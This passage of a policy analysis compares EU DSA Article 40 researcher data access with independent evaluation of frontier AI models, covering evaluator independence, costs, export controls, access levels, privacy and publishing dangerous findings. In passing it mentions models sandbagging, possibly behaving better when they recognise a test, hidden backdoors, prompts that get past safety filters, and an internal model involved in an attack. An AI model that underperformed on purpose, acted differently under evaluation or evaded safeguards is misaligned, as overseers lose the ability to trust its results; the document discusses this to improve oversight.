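A law that applied Article 40's tests to every outsider would exclude firms with useful staff and equipment while there are still few evaluators. It would make more sense to keep the affiliation test for independent researchers and judge evaluators by their conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions offer a starting point, although they seem to allow a flat fee. Brundage and colleagues go further on payment, calling for an urgent search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the company they audit.

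Staff with outside jobs create a further difficulty. Quintais discusses a German case in which the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had included one of his pictures in an AI training dataset. The Hamburg Regional Court treated LAION's work as non-commercial research, even though companies used the dataset and some LAION members did paid work for such companies.

The ruling could help a non-profit evaluator qualify as a research organisation even if its staff also advise AI developers. But the DSA also requires each applicant to be independent of commercial interests, so a regulator could accept the organisation and still reject an employee who consults for OpenAI.

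Both tests also leave out a researcher's dependence on a company for future access. The independence test covers commercial interests, and the research-organisation test covers control by a company, for example as a shareholder. METR's investigators took no fee from OpenAI, and OpenAI did not control METR, but the investigators still admitted that worry about future access had affected how they wrote their report. METR could truthfully declare its independence and have the same worry the next time. A legal right of access would reduce that worry more than a stricter declaration would.

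Government institutes would easily pass a test of commercial independence, but a minister who wants a trade deal or a new data centre may not welcome a damaging report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence. Article 40 has no separate condition on political influence, perhaps because most applicants were always going to be academics.

### What agent testing costs, and who pays

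Testing AI agents can cost far more than asking a chatbot questions. An agent may work for hours, and evaluators often have to pay for a second model to analyse what the first one did. METR's investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 in free credits, or about $300 for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it received, although some of the credits presumably went on analysing other material. At that rate, the maximum grant in OpenAI's programme for researchers would have covered about three transcripts.

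That investigation was unusually large, and a researcher can learn something useful from a few hundred short questions. But the $400,000 did not include salaries, and most of the work was studying what agents had already done. Researchers who want to run hundreds of agents through a long hacking exercise must also pay to run them. For comparison, 58 per cent of respondents to the Irish survey saw funding as a barrier to research in which the company supplies the data.

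There is a case for METR's policy of refusing fees but accepting credits, because staff can't spend credits on rent or salaries, and larger credits allow closer scrutiny of the company that provides them. But credits also determine how much testing is possible. A university could replace a $1,000 grant from its own budget, while few non-profits could easily find $400,000. A developer that disliked one report could therefore weaken the next by giving fewer credits, without banning anyone.

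Under Article 40, a regulator would at least know if a developer gave researchers free credits. Coimisiún na Meán wants applicants to disclose non-monetary contributions, such as equipment and staff time, and these would seem to include free credits. Disclosure lets readers judge a result with that support in mind, but researchers would still lose the credits if the developer stopped giving them.

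Dependence should be much weaker if researchers are entitled to free access. In its decision on X, the Commission took the view that charging researchers for public data unlawfully restricts their use of it, particularly when no free alternative exists. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice are already expected to give some independent evaluators free access to a model after its release.

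Applying the principle to AI would be more expensive. Serving another thousand existing posts costs a platform very little, whereas every hour that an agent works uses computing power the developer could have sold. A right to free access would need a minimum amount, because otherwise researchers might use up their allowance in an afternoon, and a maximum to discourage waste. A regulator could set a budget for each approved project, or developers could pay into a common pool. Harrington and Vermeulen's proposal for an independent body that distributes credits would also prevent developers from rewarding or punishing particular researchers.

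Money and experience are also concentrated in a few places. METR is in Berkeley, California, Apollo Research is in London, and the two government institutes with the most established testing arrangements belong to the US and the UK. The auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues lists 27 organisations among its authors' affiliations. Apart from Mila in Montreal, interface in Berlin and SaferAI in Paris, almost all of them are American or British. The list shows who is helping to design AI auditing rather than who carries out tests, but several of the organisations do both.

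### National security and export controls

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

The policy was formally voluntary. An executive order issued the same month called for a framework to give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

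X itself decided to turn away researchers from outside the EU, and the Commission could tell it to stop. In June, the government made the decision for Anthropic. A developer in that position might be willing to work with an evaluator in Berlin, and fining it for refusing would not give the evaluator access to the model.

Export controls also depend on facts that don't matter under Article 40. They generally restrict where a technology goes and who receives it, and under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US can count as an export. Travelling to a secure room in San Francisco might therefore not help an evaluator from Berlin. White-box access seems most likely to be restricted, because it can reveal how a model works. But the June episode suggests that export controls could also cover queries, since Anthropic's customers use its models through the company's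 own service and do not download them.

A single 19-day withdrawal is weak evidence of a lasting regional barrier. The department acted against two models, and there is no public case of it stopping an evaluator because of nationality. The episode does show that the government can act against models and will do so at short notice. Even a short interruption can ruin a test, since 19 days is about two thirds of the minimum testing time the Code of Practice expects for most evaluations.

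Governments have reason to worry that someone who obtained a model's weights or a version without safeguards could use it for a cyberattack. A rule based only on academic affiliation would not reliably keep such a person out. But nationality is a poor substitute for checking individuals, because a rule that admits American professors and excludes Brazilian ones does so regardless of how careful each person is.

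The DSA offers little guidance on this conflict. Its delegated act lets a regulator take longer over an application if sharing the data might endanger the EU's security, but it has no procedure for cases where another country forbids the company to share. The EU could order an American developer to admit a French evaluator while the US government prohibited it. The EU and the US would probably have to agree in advance on export licences for approved evaluators, with conditions on staff and premises.

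Such an agreement would help evaluators in allied countries first. Those in London would have a good chance of benefiting, given the UK institute's existing work with American developers. A researcher in São Paulo would probably have to wait much longer, despite having the same right to platform data as one in Paris when studying a risk in the EU.

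## Asking for data and testing a model

Article 40 gives researchers a right to data that a platform already holds. Someone testing a frontier model needs a working system to put into situations its developer may never have tried. A researcher who suspects that TikTok recommends extreme diets to teenagers asks for records of what it showed them. An evaluator who suspects that a model can plan a break-in gives it the task and watches what it does, because there may be no record yet, even at the developer, of whether it can.

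Under Article 40, researchers can ask for the results of A/B tests, in which a platform shows two groups of users different versions of a feature. This is the closest Article 40 comes to experiments, but it covers only tests that the platform chose to run. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) reports that Meta insisted platforms should not have to create new data, for instance by building new logging tools. A researcher might ask what teenagers would see if TikTok ignored how long they watched each video. If TikTok has never tried this, it can object that the data does not exist.

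A right to "data" about an AI model would cause the same problem with almost every new question, so a law for frontier models would have to include a right to run tests, and sometimes to alter the model first.

Evaluators would still need records to answer some questions. A test may show that a trick gets past a model's safeguards once in fifty attempts, but not how many customers have tried it. METR's investigation at OpenAI relied almost entirely on records.

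### Naming data that outsiders can't see

Researchers have to describe the data they want, and platforms expect the request to be specific, but only the platforms know what they collect, infer and store. *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can lead to a deadlock. If researchers ask for familiar data, the platform may say they could get it elsewhere. If they ask for less visible data, the platform may deny having it, and they have no way to check.

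Goanta and colleagues used Romania's 2024 presidential election to work through the problem. A little-known candidate won the first round, and the Constitutional Court annulled the result. Journalists and intelligence agencies had pointed to fake accounts, undisclosed payments to influencers, and gifts to people who streamed political content on TikTok.

Goanta and colleagues used earlier studies of elections to list the data that an investigation would need. They then searched TikTok's privacy policy and help pages for signs that the company held this data, and checked whether researchers could already get it through TikTok's research API or from users willing to donate their own data.

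Neither source gave researchers the data they needed on recommendations or moderation. The API returned at most the "top" 1,000 comments, with no definition of "top". TikTok disclosed in its privacy policy that it infers attributes "such as" age range and gender, but it didn't give a full list. Researchers couldn't get these inferred attributes, so they could count reactions to a campaign video but not tell which groups the campaign had reached.

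This kind of search gives applicants public evidence that the data exists, but it works only for data the company mentions somewhere. It also takes a lot of work for an uncertain result. Two of the paper's authors were on a team whose application the Irish regulator later refused, partly because the team had not adequately justified the data and period it asked for.

*Seeing in the dark* argues for a broader reading of Article 40 because researchers face "unknown unknowns" and may need wide access to data about a whole system before they can narrow their request. But the law allows only necessary and proportionate access, and a regulator can't easily judge the safeguards for a dataset that nobody has described. It would be more practical to let researchers see documentation and a small sample before they complete their request.

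*Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* describes meetings in which some platforms proposed that researchers supply hypotheses for the platforms to test themselves. That would avoid the deadlock, because a company's staff know what data they have, but researchers would have to trust the company's answer. AI evaluators sometimes have to accept something similar. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once gave METR a statement that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results, and that METR would have known even less without it.

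### What the catalogues list

The EU's remedy is a data catalogue, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) requires every designated service to publish. The catalogue describes the data that vetted researchers can request, including its structure, and suggests a way of providing access. It should cover data on the systemic risks that the company identified in its yearly assessment and on what the company did about them. Companies can reuse documentation they wrote for advertisers or app developers.

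Catalogues need not be exhaustive, and researchers may request data that the catalogues omit. A company therefore can't put data out of reach by leaving it off the list, but researchers still have to guess what unlisted data exists. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* concludes that the final rules did not resolve the standoff.

The first catalogues appeared in November 2025. Annabell found that Meta and Google linked to existing datasets and APIs, while TikTok, Amazon and Temu published tables of mainly numerical measures. The fashion retailer Zalando offered the widest range, including A/B tests and documents about moderation. Its catalogue suggests that the other companies limited theirs more by choice than out of practical necessity.

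The companies have room to choose because neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". In the consultation on the draft, Booking.com and Amazon argued that the word should cover only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. The recitals support a broader reading, since their examples include information about moderation systems and processes. But a researcher who asks for TikTok's instructions to its moderators could still have to argue that a document counts as data. Annabell warns that the narrow reading would marginalise qualitative research.

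Even a long catalogue may not explain what its terms mean. A researcher who requests all "political" posts needs to know how the platform decides that a post is political. Knott, in *What scientific research programme does DSA Article 40 enable?*, asks whether catalogues should include these definitions. They would help researchers avoid requesting a category that excludes much of what they want to study.

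Companies can also change their catalogues at any time without publishing a list of changes. By 19 August 2026, GESIS's *Data Catalogue Monitor* had recorded 655 changes across 25 platforms, 45 of them classed as significant. These numbers need some caution. A small AI model helps assess the changes, and it classed a new link to Pornhub's transparency reports as substantive. The German version of Bing's page lost 45 links on 13 August and gained 44 the next day, which looks more like a loading error than a change of policy. The copies GESIS keeps are still useful, because a team may spend weeks on an application and then need to prove that the catalogue listed the dataset when they started.

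Outsiders have tried to document data that the catalogues leave out. Motyl's *Platform Datasets* compares the data inside platforms with what their APIs provide. In a keynote that Bruns wrote up, Weller recommended similar work by Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, which published Motyl's report. She urged researchers to consider data beyond what APIs usually offer, particularly for search engines, whose internal data is even less well understood.

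### What users see and what researchers get

Knowing that a dataset exists doesn't help much if half of it is missing. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer compared what two test accounts saw on TikTok and Instagram with what the companies' research APIs could provide. A program ran the accounts, which belonged to no real person, and watched mainly political content. It saved each post as soon as it appeared, along with the information the platform sent to the browser. Over more than 200 hours, it collected more than 4,000 posts.

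| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | For You | Explore |
| Period | 8 January to 25 February 2025 | 16 July to 6 November 2024 |
| Election | German federal election | US presidential election |
| Posts available to researchers | About 75% | About 50% |
| Items of information about a post available to researchers | 32 of 186 (17%) | 100 of 236 (42%) |

The figure for Instagram posts is out of date because it reflects an old rule that gave researchers full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The latest threshold would exclude only about 2.5 per cent of the posts in the sample, although researchers could still lose posts for other reasons.

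The 17 per cent figure for TikTok comes from a comparison other researchers made in July 2023, and the count for Instagram is based on a single post. Many of the missing items may be useless to researchers, but judging by their names, some recorded fact-checking labels, content warnings or limits on how widely a post could spread. Without these, a researcher may see that a false story reached few people but not whether the platform had limited its spread.

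Some gaps don't depend on the sample. Neither API provides Stories or live streams. On Meta's services, posts from a new account may take up to four days to appear in the research tool. If someone creates an account just before an election, spreads a rumour and deletes the posts two days later, researchers may never find them there.

These are problems with public data, and vetted researchers might get better data. Under the delegated act, poor quality can be a reason to request data that is already available elsewhere. According to *Little mentioning, moderate attention, great relevance*, academics and NGOs put data quality on the agenda during the Commission's consultations. Meta also raised it, but argued that giving researchers access was futile because platform data was too poor to be useful. Regulators need independent comparisons like Bekavac and Mayer's to settle that dispute, because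 they can't settle it by asking the company.

An AI evaluator could do a similar check with less work by sending the same questions to the version the developer supplied and to the public product. If the answers differ more than chance would explain, the evaluator can ask the developer why.

### Repeating a result

Researchers who analyse the same platform records twice should get the same result, but another team may not be able to obtain the same records. TikTok requires users of its research API to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything that is no longer available. Meta sends researchers lists of posts they must delete. A team checking a study of election rumours a year later could therefore find many of the rumours missing from the data.

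The vetted route restricts platforms' power to impose such deletion rules, but the approved team may not share the data. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that reviewers would then struggle to check the findings, and suggest that very sensitive research may need new forms of peer review.

By contrast, an evaluator can repeat a model test, but the answer may change from one run to the next because models usually generate text partly at random. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails all *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the success rate is 2 per cent, an evaluator who tries 50 times has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no success. With 150 attempts, that chance falls to about 5 per cent.

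A test report needs to give the number of attempts and the settings as well as the best answer. Log-probabilities can reduce the number of attempts needed. Another team can repeat the test only if the model still exists, and Charnock and colleagues add that continued access to replaced versions would make it harder for developers to publish only their best runs.

### What evaluators can conclude at each access level

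Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine model access, technical information and time. Each level includes everything in the previous one.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries to the model, including versions from partway through training and a helpful-only version; its written reasoning; the ability to switch off filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, log-probabilities, sampling settings and the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, training towards an objective the evaluator sets, and direct access to the filters |
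| Information | The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the model's tools, risky topics in the training data, a summary of internal tests, and details of safeguards | How the developer ran its tests, and more about the model's configuration | Full internal reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
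| What an evaluator can conclude | Whether there are obvious dangers | A more reliable estimate of what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold | The most accurate estimate, with checks on the developer's own claims |

Suppose a model fails a hacking exercise. An evaluator with AL1 could test a version with fewer safeguards to see whether the model had refused or lacked the skill. The model's written reasoning might show that it had found the weak point in the network but decided not to exploit it. If neither check revealed anything, the evaluator could report only that the model hadn't succeeded with the methods tried.

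With AL2, the evaluator could train the model on examples of similar exercises. If the model then succeeded, its original failure would be weak evidence of what someone willing to retrain it could achieve. This matters most when customers can fine-tune the model themselves. Success after training wouldn't show that an ordinary customer could get the same help from the standard product, so the report would need to keep the results from before and after training separate.

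With AL3, the evaluator could look for signs of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. They might find activity inside the model linked to the correct answer even when it gives a wrong one. They could also read the developer's transcripts to see whether its staff got a better result from the same exercise.

The case for AL3 comes mostly from work on open models, whose internals anyone can examine. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried these methods on a closed frontier model. They thought developers could clearly provide AL2. But even AL1, the lowest level, includes at least 20 business days, so the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had too little time to meet it, regardless of what else they received.

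More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. Log-probabilities, for example, save time. But an evaluator who can only send queries may miss a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger), even with a full description of the training data. A legal order that required only "access to the model" would therefore be too vague. It would have to specify the version, the controls, the supporting information and the number of days, much as a reasoned request specifies platform data and how researchers will receive it.

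The developer would also have to provide the software that lets the model act. A model that can only write text may fail a task that it could complete if it were able to run commands and correct its mistakes. Charnock and colleagues note that this software can change performance considerably even when the model stays the same.

### When the tested version differs from the one in use

The results of a good test can still mislead people if the developer changes the model between testing and release. A late round of training could make the model better at a task it had failed, or make it refuse requests it had answered.

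Meta's Llama 4 release is a documented example, although it involved a popularity ranking rather than a safety test. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high score for Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. People who downloaded Maverick got a different version, and LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer.

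Two products can also share a model but have different safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 do. An evaluator could use results from Mythos to estimate what the underlying model can do, but not how well Fable's filters would stop a customer from using those capabilities. If the evaluator tests only with the filters on, the model may look safer than it would be once someone found a way around them.

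Even the correct version of a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rate of deception might have been partly due to its ability to recognise that it was being tested.

Developers could prevent the simpler mix-ups by giving every version a permanent identifier and telling evaluators what changed before release. Evaluators could then repeat a small part of the test on the final version with the same settings. If the results differed, they would need time to repeat the rest, and a developer facing a launch date may not want to give them that time.

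### A catalogue for a frontier developer

The platform catalogues offer a starting point for an AI version, which could contain entries like these:

| Entry | What the developer would list | What an outsider could then request |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Released and retired versions, their safeguards, and the dates they were in use | The exact version behind a reported failure |
| Internal deployments | Models that only staff use, what they use them for, and which tools the models can operate | A test under the same conditions as in the company |
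| Past evaluations | Who tested which version, for what danger, by what method and for how long | The full results, or a chance to repeat the test |
| Incident records | Types of failure, the versions involved, and which logs the company kept | Transcripts from a particular type of incident |

Charnock and colleagues list technical information that could supply much of the detail in a catalogue. They put a list of the incident types a company tracks at their lowest level of disclosure, so this part should not be especially hard to provide. The individual incident records would need more protection, because they may contain users' conversations or describe weaknesses an attacker could use.

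The catalogue should also include a dated list of changes and a definition of each category. If one company counts every blocked attack as an incident and another counts only successful ones, the more careful company could appear more dangerous. Researchers should be able to request things that the catalogue omits, as they can under the DSA.

The standoff would be milder for released models than for platforms. Evaluators can find out what a model can do by testing it, so they don't need to know everything in advance. They would still have to guess about internal documents and earlier test results, but they could start work while waiting for them.

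The standoff would return over unreleased models, and it would be worse. A researcher studying TikTok knows that it exists and recommends videos, but before the attack on Hugging Face, an outsider would have had little chance of naming the internal OpenAI model that did most of the damage, let alone explaining why they needed to test it. A public catalogue could have revealed the model, but developers would object that competitors could also use it to learn what they were building.

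The law could let evaluators request a model by description instead of by name. The EU's Code of Practice already describes released models by their capabilities and safeguards. An evaluator could ask to test the most capable model that a company lets operate on its own network. The company would identify the model and provide access under confidentiality rules.

The company would still decide which model fits the description, and the evaluator might not know if it chose a weaker one. A regulator could check the choice against a confidential register of internal models. Developers would have to register a model when staff start using it for real work, or earlier if it passes a set capability test, because registering models only at release would miss the unreleased ones, which most need to be on the register.

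A register also doesn't guarantee that a model will still be available, as METR's investigators found at OpenAI. An AI law could require developers to keep any model involved in a serious incident in a form that investigators can run.

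## Privacy, trade secrets and dangerous capabilities

Article 40's safeguards protect users' personal data, the security of the platform's service, and the platform's confidential information, especially trade secrets. Someone who tests an AI model with questions they wrote puts few people's privacy at risk. But they could learn how to copy the model or get it to help with an attack. Article 40 has rules that would partly cover copying, but none designed for models that could help with attacks.

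### What researchers may have to provide

If a university team applied to study which videos TikTok showed to individual teenagers over six months, the Irish regulator would set the terms of access based partly on the risks and safeguards described in the application. The European Commission's delegated act lists measures for the regulator to consider but lets it decide how strict to be in each case.

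The team might start with a data protection impact assessment, which sets out how a project could harm the people in the data. For example, someone might recognise a teenager from their viewing history and guess that they had an eating disorder. The team would also explain how it will encrypt the records, who can open them, how it will respond to a breach and when it will delete them. The regulator looks at whether the researchers have had data-protection training and at any non-disclosure agreement they propose to sign with TikTok.

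For data this sensitive, the regulator could require a secure processing environment, run by TikTok or an outside provider. The operator has to document that each researcher has a personal login and can reach only the data in the reasoned request, and that it logs their access. It must also provide enough computing power for the project, since a slow machine could make a large study impossible.

The researchers and TikTok each need a legal basis under the GDPR. TikTok's basis is the legal obligation to share data that a reasoned request creates, so it can't treat the GDPR as a general reason to refuse. The researchers have to rely on a task in the public interest or on a legitimate interest, and they must meet a further condition if the data reveals someone's health, religion or political views. Data-protection authorities can still examine what the researchers do with the data after the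 regulator has approved their request.

### The missing data-protection guidance

In September 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, adopted its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which don't cover researcher access. They have no chapter on it, and the only Article 40 in their table of contents is the GDPR's, on codes of conduct. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) acknowledged that respondents had noticed the gap, and it promised to address researcher access separately. Companies and business associations sent 18 of the 33 responses, and academic and research institutions sent 4.

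For now, the most useful guidance is a more general draft from April, the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). Researchers should use anonymous data if it can answer their question, and otherwise pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and someone keeps the key separately. They should use data that directly identifies people only when strictly necessary.

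A team that only counts how many teenagers saw videos about extreme diets probably needs only anonymous data, which the GDPR does not cover. But a team that follows the same teenagers for six months needs a code for each of them to connect the records, so all the GDPR's duties still apply. The EDPB also wants researchers to consider harms other than loss of privacy, such as discrimination, and the effects on people's relatives and friends.

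Meta responded to the draft by warning of "regulatory stacking", in which platforms have to satisfy the GDPR's research safeguards on top of the DSA's. It asked the EDPB to confirm that a platform and a researcher are each responsible only for their own use of the data. It also wants the rules on sensitive data to apply to the researcher alone if the data doesn't look sensitive when the platform provides it. For instance, a researcher might be able to infer someone's religion from a list of the accounts they follow, even though the list doesn't include it.

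Platforms and researchers would both benefit from a clear division of responsibility. Meta's position on inferences is partly reasonable, because the researcher decides whether to make them. But that position would give more of the legal work to universities, which usually have far fewer data-protection lawyers than Meta.

### Objections about secrets and about safety

A platform can seek an amendment to a data access request only if it lacks the data or if access would seriously weaken security or confidentiality. Neither ground mentions users' privacy, which the regulator should already have addressed when setting the terms of access.

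Trade secrets are the more likely source of disputes. TikTok might object to revealing how much weight its recommendation system gives to watch time compared with likes. Commercial concerns like this wouldn't automatically justify a refusal. Article 40, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Art. 40 DSA*, would require TikTok to suggest another means of access, or other data that would still be good enough for the study. The company might offer to let researchers examine the figures in a secure environment and publish only general conclusions.

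The same approach could protect many of an AI developer's secrets. If a developer feared that an evaluator would steal its model, the regulator could require the evaluator to work through the developer's own systems.

The two grounds fit helpful-only models badly, though. Such a model could help someone plan a cyberattack on a hospital without exposing any trade secret or weakening the developer's own service. The developer would have good reason to object but no obvious legal ground. A law for AI therefore needs a separate ground for serious danger to the public. It should also require the developer to propose a safer way to run the test. Without that requirement, companies could use the new ground to refuse almost any request involving biology or hacking.

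### Where privacy matters in AI research

The table shows how much of the GDPR paperwork would apply to a test that uses the evaluator's own prompts, compared with the TikTok study and with research on people's conversations with a chatbot.

| Measure | Teenagers' viewing records | A model test with the evaluator's own prompts | Users' conversations with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis under the GDPR | Needed | Rarely needed | Needed |
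| Data protection impact assessment | Probably needed | Usually unnecessary | Very probably needed |
| Removing people's identities | Possible, but may prevent the study | Little or nothing to remove | Difficult, because the text itself can identify people |
| Encryption, access controls and logs | Protect the teenagers | Protect the model and the test results | Protect the users, and sometimes the model too |
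| Non-disclosure agreement | Depends on the data | Likely for an unreleased model | Likely |

Coimisiún na Meán asks applicants to show GDPR compliance if they request any personal data. An application form for AI research could start with a question about whether evaluators are requesting personal data, and let those who aren't skip the privacy section.

Some evaluators would have to handle personal data even though they wrote all the prompts. For example, someone testing whether a model reveals private addresses will have to handle real addresses if it does. Charnock and colleagues' highest level of disclosure also includes controlled searches of the training data, which may contain personal information that the developer collected from the web.

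The full privacy burden applies when researchers want to read users' conversations. They might need to do this to study how a chatbot responds to people who mention suicide, because invented prompts can't show how often people mention it or what they write.

A dispute over search data suggests that these conversations would be hard to anonymise. The Digital Markets Act, another EU law on large technology companies, requires Google's parent company Alphabet to share search data with rival search engines. The EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), wrote to the Commission that the planned anonymisation covers only the person who searched. The GDPR still protects anyone else whose details appear in the data. Talus said the comments were specific to that case, but chatbots raise the same difficulty. If a woman asks a chatbot for advice about her sister's drinking, removing the woman's name doesn't protect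 the sister.

Her conversation also contains health information, which has extra protection under the GDPR. Under the EDPB's draft, researchers can sometimes use sensitive information that people have clearly made public, for instance on social media, but a private chat is not public. Researchers would need either a law that allows the study or explicit consent. The woman could donate her conversation, but she couldn't consent on her sister's behalf. A right of access to chatbot conversations would therefore need its own rules for sensitive data, and it would make sense to keep this right separate from the right to test models.

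### What deeper access to a model puts at risk

Charnock and colleagues set out what each kind of access adds to an evaluation and what could go wrong. The weights listed in the table are the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer.

| What the evaluator gets | What it adds | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | More accurate estimates | Someone works out the model's size and parts of its design |
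| Activations and gradients | A chance to find dangerous abilities that questions alone miss | Someone reconstructs parts of the model, perhaps even its weights |
| Fine-tuning | A better estimate of the most the model could do | The training examples leak and help others remove its safeguards |
| Direct access to safety filters | Tests aimed at particular weaknesses | Attackers learn which weaknesses to use |
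| Details of the training data | Clues about which dangerous topics the model has learned | Competitors copy the developer's methods |
| A helpful-only version | Evidence of what the model can do when it doesn't refuse | A malicious evaluator gets help with an attack |

People can also copy a model by collecting large numbers of its answers and training a rival model on them, which is called distillation. Evaluators add little to this risk for a released model, because any customer can collect its answers. They could add more if they saw an unreleased model or its raw written reasoning, which may show a rival how the model reached its answers. A developer could limit the risk by capping queries and checking the logs for bulk collection.

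Charnock and colleagues suggest, as a technical protection, that evaluators work through an API that lets them examine the model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Non-disclosure agreements and agreed rules for the visit would provide legal protection.

Most of the other controls come from existing inspections and audits, and draw on guidance from bank and medicines regulators, among others. Companies can screen and escort visitors, and ban wireless connections on devices they bring. They can also give each person access only to what their task requires, and divide sensitive tasks so that nobody can complete them alone.

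These controls work better against leaks and theft than against misuse of a helpful-only model, because the evaluator may read and remember a dangerous answer. Having a second person present would be safer. So would removing the model's refusals only in the field under test, where possible, so that a team studying cyberattacks wouldn't also get help with pathogens.

Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits of more access might outweigh the risks, because companies often agree to outside assessments that no law requires. But companies have mostly volunteered only to let evaluators query their models, which is weak evidence that deeper access, such as access to gradients, would be worth the risk.

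The stronger argument for access to a model's internals is that some dangers can't be found without it. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which attacks on a model's internals revealed dangerous abilities that ordinary questioning had not revealed. If a developer is about to release a much more capable model, missing such an ability could do more harm than leaking a trade secret.

One of the risks they list, damage to a company's reputation if worrying behaviour becomes public, should not count against access at all. A developer understandably wants to avoid this, but independent testing would be of little use to the public if it could never embarrass the company.

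### Publishing results that could help an attacker

Vetted researchers must commit to publishing their results free of charge within a reasonable time. Article 40 limits this duty only to protect users' rights under the GDPR. It states no exception for trade secrets or dangerous findings, although the regulator's confidentiality terms may restrict what researchers can reveal.

The duty to publish results rarely has to be a problem for research on platforms. A team can report how often TikTok recommended extreme diets to teenagers without identifying any of them. But if an evaluator finds a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a toxin, publishing the prompt would let anyone use it. Publishing only the conclusion would arguably meet the duty, which covers "research results", but other researchers couldn't check the finding.

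With staged disclosure, the evaluator would publish the conclusion immediately and give the method to a small group of approved researchers, who could try to reproduce the result, and perhaps to others later. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division between full and redacted audit reports, and would sometimes give regulators the full version. Staged disclosure works well when the conclusion is harmless without the details. Its weakness is that most readers have to trust the people who have seen those details.

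When a safeguard is faulty, it makes sense to publish the flaw after it is fixed. The evaluator tells the developer which words got past its filter, and publishes them once the filter blocks them. This requires a deadline, such as the 30 business days in the EU's Code of Practice, because a company could otherwise claim to be working on the problem for years. The fix may block only the exact words in the report, and a reader could find a variation that still works, so the evaluator should test a few variations before publishing.

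If the model itself has become good at designing toxins, the developer may have no quick fix. The developer can add another filter, but the model still has the ability, and anyone who stole the weights could use it. The evaluator should report this finding to a regulator straight away. A regulator that received reports about several companies could also notice that their models shared a weakness. But a report that only officials can read doesn't help outside researchers or the public, and officials may want to keep it secret to avoid criticism for allowing the model's release.

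The best arrangement would combine these approaches, depending on the finding. Every serious finding would go to the regulator in full, so that the evaluator and the company were never the only ones who had it. The evaluator would publish the conclusion as soon as it was safe to do so, and the method once the problem was fixed or independent researchers judged that the method would no longer help an attacker much.

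The company should not decide what to leave out. A public statement on whether it has removed anything important, like the one in METR's report on OpenAI, is a good minimum, but readers learn from it only that something is missing. Evaluators shouldn't make the final decision either, because they may underestimate how useful a detail would be to an attacker.

A small panel attached to the regulator could settle disagreements. The delegated act already provides for outside experts with no financial or personal ties to the platform or the researchers and no interest in the outcome, and the same conditions would suit this panel. A developer would have a short, fixed period to identify the passages it wanted removed and explain the danger or trade secret involved. If it missed the deadline, the evaluator could publish, unless the evaluator or the regulator had concerns of their own. Brundage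 and colleagues want companies to be allowed to correct factual errors without influencing an auditor's conclusions, and the panel should apply the same rule.

Any removal should have an expiry date, after which the panel would have to justify it again. The published version should state how much is missing, why, and whether it affects the conclusions. Evaluators should also be able to challenge a removal in court, since a government could pressure the panel to protect a successful company.

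Restricting findings could also cause a problem for studies that use personal data. According to Meta, the EDPB's draft treats publication as one sign that a project is real scientific research. Under the draft, researchers whose work lacks one of these signs have to show why it still qualifies. Meta wants the EDPB to accept that confidential research can be scientific. That would also help a university team that had to withhold part of a study on biological risks.

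### Bringing the analysis to the data or the model

Supporters of secure environments hope to avoid much of this conflict by letting researchers analyse material without taking it away. OpenMined's *DSA Article 40 after EDMO* argues for using this approach with platforms. OpenMined is a non-profit that builds tools for this purpose, so it has an interest in regulators adopting them.

A researcher who wants to know how often TikTok shows extreme diets to 14-year-olds would write a program and send it to a system close to TikTok's internal records. The system would run the program and check the results before releasing them. It would withhold any result that covered too few people, to avoid identifying them. The researcher would get a table of totals and a signed record of how the program produced it.

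OpenMined argues that this approach protects users and trade secrets while giving researchers better data than an ordinary API, and that Article 40 already allows it. The argument is convincing for questions that totals can answer. The approach could also help with peer review. Coimisiún na Meán doesn't let vetted researchers share data with reviewers, but a reviewer might be able to rerun the same program without receiving the data. The regulator would probably still have to allow this explicitly.

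OpenMined itself concedes that a secure environment can fail if it contains the wrong data, lacks documentation, restricts the necessary tools or produces results that nobody can check. The privacy protections can also hinder the research. A rule against reporting on small groups would hide a serious harm that affected only eight teenagers. And a program that counts chatbot conversations about suicide will make mistakes, so a person still has to read some of the private conversations to find out how many.

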